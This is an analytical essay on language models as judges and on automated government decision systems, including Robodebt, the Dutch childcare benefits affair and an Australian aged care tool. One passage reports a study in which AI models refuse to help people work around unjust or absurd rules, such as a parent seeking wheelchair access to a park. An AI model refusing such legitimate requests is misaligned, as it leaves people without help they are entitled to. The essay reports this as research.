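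The magistrates often decided similar cases differently. When the researchers matched cases with similar recorded facts, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. Charts fitted to Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most useful predictors of their decisions, though this does not show that race caused those decisions.

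The unrecorded details of each hearing could explain some of these differences, but probably not all of them. People with similar records seem to have gone home or stayed in jail partly because of which magistrate was on duty. The magistrates were hardly following one shared rule if each of them needed a different chart.

### Putting a language model in the judge's place

Experiments on real judges let researchers control details that court records leave out. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or weighed against it, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. Only the earlier ruling was relevant to the legal question.

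In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, 32 judges spent 55 minutes on the case. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors who answered a survey had expected it to matter more. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Only about sixteen judges saw each defendant, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The precedent was also deliberately weak. The experiment does not show that federal judges usually ignore precedent.

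Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and showed no sign of being moved by sympathy. Law students in an earlier version had done the same. According to a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran (2025) lightly edited in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

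Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by the legal materials alone. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports his explanation that a language model learns law from published opinions, which contain the official story of how judges decide. The war crimes experiment fits this explanation well, since the judges left the defendant's character out of their reasons. Opinions like theirs would give a model many examples of reasoning from precedent and very few of sympathy.

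### Rules and standards with newer models

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) tested whether a rule constrains a judge more than a standard does, a question the war crimes case did not address. The 61 federal judges in the study received an invented car accident case and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Both parties lived in one of those states, and the accident happened in the other.

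Half of the judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others sat in South Dakota, where a standard requires courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, the standard still pointed fairly clearly to the state where the parties lived. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

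The judges spent 50 minutes with the materials. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. This time they found no effect of sympathy. According to a post on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both approaches. Judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard also tended to apply the older rule.

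Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models did less well. The results suggest that formalism became stronger as models improved and was not peculiar to GPT-4o.

A perfect score means less under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran count any departure from the expected answer as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may depart from that answer by using the freedom the standard gives. The experiment also tested one technical question with a known answer. Federal judges normally have clerks to research such questions, but the judges in the experiment did not.

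Standards such as "reasonable" leave more room for disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel, 2026) compared chatbots' judgments of what is reasonable with people's. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. Legal scholars have long argued that views of reasonable conduct differ between social groups. If so, a chatbot's judgments can match the average view and still be closer to one group's view than another's.

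### Whether a formalist model can see a rule's purpose

Nunes and colleagues found that language models do not generally apply a rule's text without regard to its purpose, although the war crimes result might suggest that they would exclude the guide dog from the restaurant. They gave their cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, and all four took account of both text and purpose.

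The original cases were on the web, so the models might have memorised the answers. The researchers wrote matching cases after the models were trained, and the results held up. Unexpectedly, people gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

An August 2026 version of the paper adds newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the rating scale, the models still responded to both a rule's text and its purpose. Their average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-oss gave more weight to purpose when they reasoned longer.

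This correlation slightly overstates how closely the models match people, because half of the cases are easy ones, like the noisy dog, and a model that got only those right would score fairly well. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted the settings to increase the variation. A model can therefore reproduce the public's average view of the guide dog without showing how much people disagree about it.

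These results are consistent with *Judge AI*. GPT-4o took account of a rule's purpose, which is a legal consideration that courts discuss openly, and ignored a war criminal's likeable manner, which is not. "Formalist" is therefore a fair word for a model that disregards sympathy, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model only reads words literally.

Recognising that a rule misfires is also different from acting on it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In one scenario, a parent wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. The study found that models refuse such requests even when there is a good reason to break the rule. These refusals are perhaps consistent with Schauer's example of a police officer who may not add exceptions to a surveillance law, but they leave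 people like the parent without help.

### Is a formalist judge a better judge?

The best argument for formalism is, first, that a judge who follows the legal materials gives reasons the losing side can check. The war crimes judges left some of their reasons out of their opinions. If a judge upholds a conviction because the defendant is unpleasant and then writes about precedent, the defendant cannot answer the real reason on appeal. Formalism also makes similar people more likely to get similar results, which the Houston magistrates often failed to provide. When the law itself is harsh, applying it openly shows the legislature what it has enacted, much as Fresno's council learned about its watering rules.

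A study of criminal sentencing seems to support this view. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that human judges chose for the same case. Every model's sentences deviated less from that average than the judges' sentences did. This is mainly a sign of consistency, although the study treats it as a sign of greater accuracy. If every judge's sentences were a year too long, the sentences of a model that matched their average exactly would also be a year too long.

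Posner disagrees. He argues that the model resembles law students, and experienced judges are supposed to be better at the job than students. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, judges have learned when applying a rule strictly would produce an injustice, and the legal system tacitly depends on them to prevent it.

Eric Alston and William Lehr give a more theoretical version of the argument, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They describe three kinds of case in which the existing legal materials do not determine the outcome. A model that faithfully follows those materials therefore has no guidance on how to decide such cases. In the first kind, the law did not anticipate the facts. In the second, the facts are clear but the standard does not settle which side of the line they fall on. In the third,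 the judge has to weigh values that have no common measure.

The experiments give Posner's argument only limited support. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to a feature the law treats as irrelevant, and they did not defend doing so. Aristotle's equitable judge departs from a rule because its author did not foresee the case, which has little to do with whether the defendant is likeable. In the car accident case, sympathy made no difference, so mercy cannot explain why judges missed the expected answer. Habit is more likely, since many of them used the older rule. Neither experiment gave judges a case like Fuller's truck or the ambulance, where their experience might have helped most.

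Formalism also does not determine what a model should do when the law leaves the choice open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 answers from five models. The researchers asked a question lawyers have argued about for decades, whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

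An agency that used either model would treat everyone consistently, but by choosing a supplier it would also have taken a position on a disputed question. The Houston magistrates at least disagree in public, and a defendant's lawyer can find out which ones are lenient. For close cases, Posner prefers "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", which is an argument about authority more than skill.

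### Changing the wording of the question

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that language models learn from so much everyday writing that they can help show how ordinary people use a word. The answer did not decide the case, but his opinion encouraged researchers to test the idea.

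In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 short disputes about insurance cover that earlier researchers had put to more than 1,300 Americans. They asked each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the policy covered the customer, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered, or that the customer was not covered.

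The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Asking one Llama model whether it agreed that the customer was *not* covered, rather than covered, changed the share of disputes it decided for the customer by 46 percentage points. A lawyer who knew this could try different wordings until one produced an answer that favored the client.

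These results look worse than they are. In one version, the model must say whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, a question many people would also get wrong, and nobody tested people on the nine versions. Several models were very small, and three gave the same answer to every dispute in the basic version. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. With a cut-off chosen to fit the data, its answers predicted the majority view of the human participants 83 percent of the time. Always answering that the customer was covered would have been right 61 percent of the time.

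GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a court cannot use the study to predict how a 2026 model would behave. The study does show that fluent answers can be unstable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 500 hard questions from real cases, repeating each question several times in identical wording. All three models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

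Models' judgments may also depend on how many rules they are shown. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026) had models judge whether a scenario broke a particular rule, first showing them only that rule and then the full set of 57, most of which were about how AI systems should behave. The models tended to find fewer violations when they could see all the rules. If the same is true of statutes, an agency that has a model check a claim one section at a time will be stricter than one that shows it the whole act, and neither may realise it.

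The stable results of Nunes and colleagues are compatible with this. They measured whether text and purpose affect ratings on average, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Averages are often enough for research, but they don't show whether the one answer a claimant gets is stable.

Some critics think better models would not solve the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's question assumes there is one correct answer about landscaping and that the model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first may also be false. If half the public would call the trampoline landscaping and half would not, a confident "yes" hides that disagreement, which is the most useful fact about the word. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, similarly reject the hope that a model can make interpretation more objective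 by supplying evidence of what words mean. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a legitimate interpretation requires more than plausible text, and that supporters of the method have not explained what else it requires.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Many governments respond to these problems by having a person check the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He compared the tasks they assign to reviewers with the evidence on what reviewers can do, and concluded that people mostly cannot perform those tasks. These policies can also make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame to the official who signs off on its decisions.

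Even experienced professionals can follow bad advice in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

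The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination by AI systems. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

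In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Another, simpler reason they might have failed is that one rejected applicant rarely shows that a system discriminates, because the rejection usually has some plausible ground. The bias becomes visible when somebody compares hundreds of decisions, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot do. The result may not carry over exactly to a benefits office, because the decisions in the experiment had no real consequences and public officials have legal duties that bankers do not.

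Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias, but the machine may not be the main cause. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Those in the second experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent national scandal over discriminatory benefit investigations had made them alert to such bias.

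Agreeing with the system can also be the sensible choice for an individual reviewer. Suppose a system's recommendations are right in 95 of every 100 cases. An official who approves them all leaves five errors. A more diligent colleague, with no information beyond what the system had, catches three of the five but also overturns four of the 95 correct recommendations. She leaves six errors and spends much longer on the files. She may also have to justify each override to a supervisor, while nobody asks the first official to justify agreeing.

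### When review works

Reviewers do better when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, and a program gives each report a risk score. A technical fault once made the program show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

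The staff had not been told about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look through the family's records, so they could notice a score that did not fit. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that following the program alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The same staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Modesto's red-light camera officer could also check the machine's output, by seeing whether a photograph was blurred.

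This evidence comes from real work, so it is more convincing than a laboratory test, but it is also less controlled. The researchers did not randomize which cases received wrong scores, and a smaller racial gap does not prove that each decision was better.

Reviewers can also reject more of an AI's bad suggestions when they don't see them straight away. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. The second group followed fewer bad suggestions, although they still followed some, and they liked these designs less. Their dislike matters to an agency whose staff can complain about such designs or find ways around them.

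Judges might need something similar. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use Newsom's opinions as case studies. They argue that a tool's design affects how critically a judge can read its output. A standard chat window presents one fluent answer, but a better screen for the landscaping question might show the answers to several wordings side by side, so that the judge could see whether they agree.

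Green proposes that before an agency relies on human review of an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny. Such evidence is not hard to collect. Airports insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention, and a benefits agency could test its reviewers the same way, with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If officials approved most of them, the agency would learn that its review doesn't work before a claimant had to find out.

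## Official inquiries into automated benefit systems

Benefit claimants can lose their rent money when an automated system is wrong, whereas most participants in experiments on human review lose nothing. When a system harms enough claimants, a government or parliament may appoint investigators who can read the emails, legal advice and system rules behind it. Investigators in Australia and the Netherlands have examined four benefit systems, which failed for different reasons. One calculated debts in a way the law did not allow. Another kept applying a rule after Parliament had made applying it discretionary. In the Dutch case, officials and judges themselves chose a harsh reading of the law. In the fourth, the Australian government deliberately removed the power to override the software.

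### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The tax office's records usually gave only a total for the year, so the scheme spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

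Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
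| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $175 |

The student owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of $425 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings stay about the same all year, and people often claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have just changed.

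The department wrote to people before raising a debt and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from a job they had left years before, it generally used the average. Staff had previously asked employers for payroll records in many of these cases. The new scheme left recipients to disprove a debt that the law required the government to establish. It also let the department send up to 20,000 letters a week, about the number of reviews it had previously carried out in a year.

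Better software would not have made the scheme lawful, because a clerk doing the same calculation by hand would have produced the same unlawful debt. But the clerk could also have phoned the employer, and the scheme removed most of the staff who used to do that.

Several people were in a position to stop the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. Early versions of the proposal included a warning that it would need new legislation, but the version that reached Cabinet in 2015 did not. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so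 other recipients had little chance of learning about his rulings. A law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice in 2018, but the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

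The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. One of its 57 recommendations was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

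The 2021 settlement included $112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The claimants returned to court because of the Commission's evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Robodebt never had a legal basis for averaging, whereas another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was designed for a law that Parliament later changed. Since 2018, the framework has penalised unemployed people who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. People receive demerits for missed tasks. After five demerits, and two checks on whether the tasks suit the person, a job seeker enters the "penalty zone". They then lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. The third failure cancels the payment, and the person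 has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said the department "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the amendment gave officials discretion not to cancel when cancelling would be pointless or inappropriate. For example, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

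The process stayed the same after the wording changed. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied, they recorded the failure, and the software immediately cancelled the payment. This had been lawful while the statute used the word "must", because there was nothing else to decide. The new wording also required someone to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure. Officials did not take this step, and the software gave them no opportunity to do so before it cancelled the payment.

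In this system, a person therefore made an evaluative judgment about the excuse in every case. The law already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody exercised the discretion Parliament had added.

The number of people affected was 964. One trade report gives 9,642, almost certainly because the Ombudsman's text prints the footnote number 2 directly after 964. A timeline in the same document confirms the lower figure. After the department had decided to stop, another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically under a different section of the law. Including them probably explains why other reports give a total of 1,009 cancellations.

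### How nobody noticed "may"

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had instructed the drafters of the amendment, told the Ombudsman that the aim was "to better reflect existing practice" and that it had planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the software cancelled payments, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

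In April 2021, after seeing a draft, Services Australia rightly asked what removing "must" would change and said a meeting was "critically important". It met with the department a few days later. The department then repeated in an email that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

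Both agencies also had quality checks, but these could not easily catch this kind of mistake. The department tested its software against its business rules, which are its own description of what the software should do. If those rules are out of date, software can pass every test and still break the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Coders have the same problem when they test their coded version of a statute against their own reading of it.

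Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took nearly six weeks to formally request advice about it. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that by March the department knew enough to act. Waiting had transferred the risk of a mistake from the department to people who were likely living below the poverty line.

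The Ombudsman found the agencies' actions contrary to law and made seven recommendations, which the agencies accepted. In 2022, Parliament had also told the head of the department to issue protections for people using digital employment services, such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the department had produced only a draft. The consulting firm Deloitte, in a separate review finished in June 2025, could give no assurance about the integrity of the computer system's decisions.

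An ombudsman's opinion lacks the force of a court ruling, but the department has started to compensate people, which suggests it does not expect to win the argument. The investigation does not establish how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances, and some might have lost the money lawfully.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Putting a person in charge of the decision, an obvious remedy after cases like these, does not always work. In the Netherlands, people made the decisions, and the results were worse for many families.

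The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest themselves. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 for a year and the allowance covers €8,000. She should pay the other €2,000 but can prove that she paid only €1,500. For years, the tax authority decided in such cases that the parent had no right to any allowance. This mother would have had to repay all €8,000, rather than €500 or an amount in proportion to the shortfall. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros after several years of claims, sometimes because of a missing signature or receipt.

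Officials also treated groups of parents as suspects. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing whether any particular family had done anything wrong. Politicians had demanded tougher action the year before, after news reports about a gang that brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits.

Software played a part in the affair, which is often described as an algorithm scandal. A risk model scored applications, and officials checked those with high scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in the model, and that this was discriminatory. The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but people decided, by interpreting the statute, that a parent who was €500 short should repay €8,000.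 A parent picked at random would have faced the same demand.

Parents challenged this interpretation, but the country's highest court for such disputes, part of the Council of State, repeatedly ruled that the law allowed no milder result. In October 2019 the court reversed its position, holding that a parent who had paid part of the costs could keep part of the allowance, and that the tax authority had to consider whether demanding the full amount was proportionate. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the court could have adopted the milder reading earlier.

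Others had warned of the problem earlier. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed Parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. The court reviewed its own record in 2021 and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

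Posner's argument for human judges depends on their knowing when applying the law strictly would be unjust. But these judges had the parents' files in front of them and still applied the strict reading for years. They probably believed they were respecting the legislature's choice, as Schauer's account of rules would often recommend, but the statute was less clear about that choice than they thought. Once the highest court had settled on an interpretation, lower courts mostly followed it, and each new ruling made the interpretation look more secure.

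The case therefore weakens the claim that people in the process will prevent harm, but it does not show that people make no difference. The same court ended the practice by reinterpreting the statute in response to individual appeals, which a fixed program could not have done unless someone changed its code.

### An aged care tool that assessors cannot override

The Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. A trained assessor visits or calls and records details of the person's health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between roughly $11,000 and $78,000 a year when the programme began. Another algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. According to HelloCare (2025), the department that runs the tool says the tool is not artificial intelligence, because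 it follows rules set out in legislation.

Published start dates for the tool differ because it arrived in stages. The Australian Government's *Changes to aged care in Australia* dates its introduction to 1 July 2024. The wider assessment system began on 9 December 2024, according to National Seniors Australia's *New aged care assessment system starts*. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* gives December 2025, apparently in error, since National Seniors described the system's launch a year earlier. The most important date here is 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme took effect and the algorithm's result became final.

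Guidance from May 2025 told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results, and HelloCare reports that the tool had buttons for doing so. The government removed this power before the launch. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that officials told a Senate hearing they had not consulted care providers or consumer groups about removing it.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) confirms that funding levels for ongoing home support are set by automated decisions under the Act. The law provides for this automation, and an assessor who replaced the result would be acting without authority. In Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework, by contrast, the software did something the law did not allow.

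Assessors can still affect the result through the information they enter, but only if the tool scores it. A parliamentary inquiry heard that notes in some free-text fields did not count towards the final assessment, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If an assessor writes that a woman's husband, who does all the lifting, is about to have surgery, the algorithm cannot take this into account unless a scored question covers it.

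The tool also repeatedly failed to account for how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The disease can progress so fast that someone who manages fairly well at the assessment needs far more care within months. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with the disease. Like any exception written into fixed rules, the pathway covers only the cases it lists, so it does not help someone with a rarer, unlisted illness that progresses just as quickly.

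### What the reviews found

People who disagree with a result can ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year under the previous system. That is about ten times as many per month. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department confirmed the decision | 92 |
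| Department changed or cancelled the decision | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Among the 224 reviews that clearly ended in a decision for or against the applicant, 59 percent led to a change. That rate is high, but the figures do not separate faults in the algorithm from mistakes in the information assessors entered. Many applicants never got a ruling, and those who withdrew may have included both people who got what they needed through a new assessment and people who gave up.

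### The government's reasons

Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the tool in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). He said that qualified clinicians always carry out the assessment and that the software only applies the rules to their findings. In his view, the system's fairness comes from rules that "have to be the same for everyone". He also credited the tool with reducing delays, saying that people had waited ten months for an assessment at the worst point and that the median wait was now under a month.

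Rae's argument from fairness deserves weight. Aged care funding is limited, so a generous assessor in one town can lengthen the queue for everyone else, and the Houston bail hearings show how much officials can differ when they apply the same standard. But consistent treatment is fair only if the rules measure need reasonably well. When the government wrote the rules, it made a single value judgment for the whole country about how much an unsteady walk should count compared with early dementia. Applying those rules is objective only in the sense that every file gets the same treatment.

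Rae also pointed out that a second person, the assessor's delegate, has to sign off on the result. A delegate can return a file that contains errors, but cannot legally change a funding level that the software has correctly calculated from accurate information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had warned earlier, in *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission*, that "a human in the loop" can be a deceptive safeguard, because the software's output may settle the matter in practice.

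The government also objected to the cost of restoring the override. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports Rae's estimate that an opposition bill to do so would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, and calls these figures unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a small number of people. If assessors used an override only for those people, it should cost fairly little. The estimate makes sense if the government expects assessors to raise funding for many people whom the tool has classified as intended. The main dispute is whether those increases would correct mistakes or simply reflect sympathy, which a trial in a few regions could have tested.

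### The Senate, the Ombudsman and the limited override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed the opposition's bill, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill's three main changes would let assessors override the tool if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a backdated reassessment. Overrides could only raise a person's assessed needs or priority, which helps explain the government's concern about cost.

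A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Hours before the Senate vote, Rae had promised a narrower power. If a delegate accepted the clinical information but thought the result did not meet a complex set of needs, the assessment organisation could refer the case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to change the outcome. In the interview, Rae said he expected very few referrals. The interviewer objected that he could hardly know the number before deciding what would trigger a referral. Rae called this a fair point, but said only about half a percent of people had asked for a review. That rate is a poor guide to how often delegates would disagree, since older people who are ill may not appeal. The department could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

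The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a separate investigation on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors still had no authority to replace its results. The department had also failed to comply with the two Robodebt recommendations, one on transparency and review and the other on an auditing body. It had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

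The investigation also helps to settle a dispute about whether the algorithm was tested before its launch. Liao reports testimony that nobody had trialled it, while the department pointed to 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that this work involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore tested a good deal, but it had not tested the system that went live with the override removed.

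The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and referred to its narrower plan. EconoTimes reports that the government expects the route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due in the first half of that year.

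Referring unusual cases to the head of the department would preserve consistency better than giving every delegate an override, because one office would see them all. It would also be slower, which matters most for people whose conditions are worsening rapidly.

### How often such systems fail

Official inquiries are good at tracing causes. Without them, outsiders would probably not know that Services Australia had asked about the word "must", or that a warning about legislation had disappeared before Robodebt reached Cabinet. Inquiries can also check what a system did against the statute and identify a legal fault, as they did in both cases.

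Official inquiries cannot provide a failure rate for automated systems, because governments investigate the systems that cause scandals and not those that have calculated pensions correctly for twenty years. Even an inquiry into a single system can leave its failure rate unknown. The aged care investigation, for example, did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or measure how often they were wrong.

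The review figures do not establish how often assessments were wrong. Rae put the total number of assessments between September 2025 and March 2026 at 260,000. The review figures do not cover exactly the same period, but 132 changed decisions would be about one in 2,000 of those assessments. Among the reviews that ended in a clear decision, more than half led to a change. The first rate misses everyone who had a wrong result and did not appeal, and the second covers mostly people who had a reason to complain, so the true error rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

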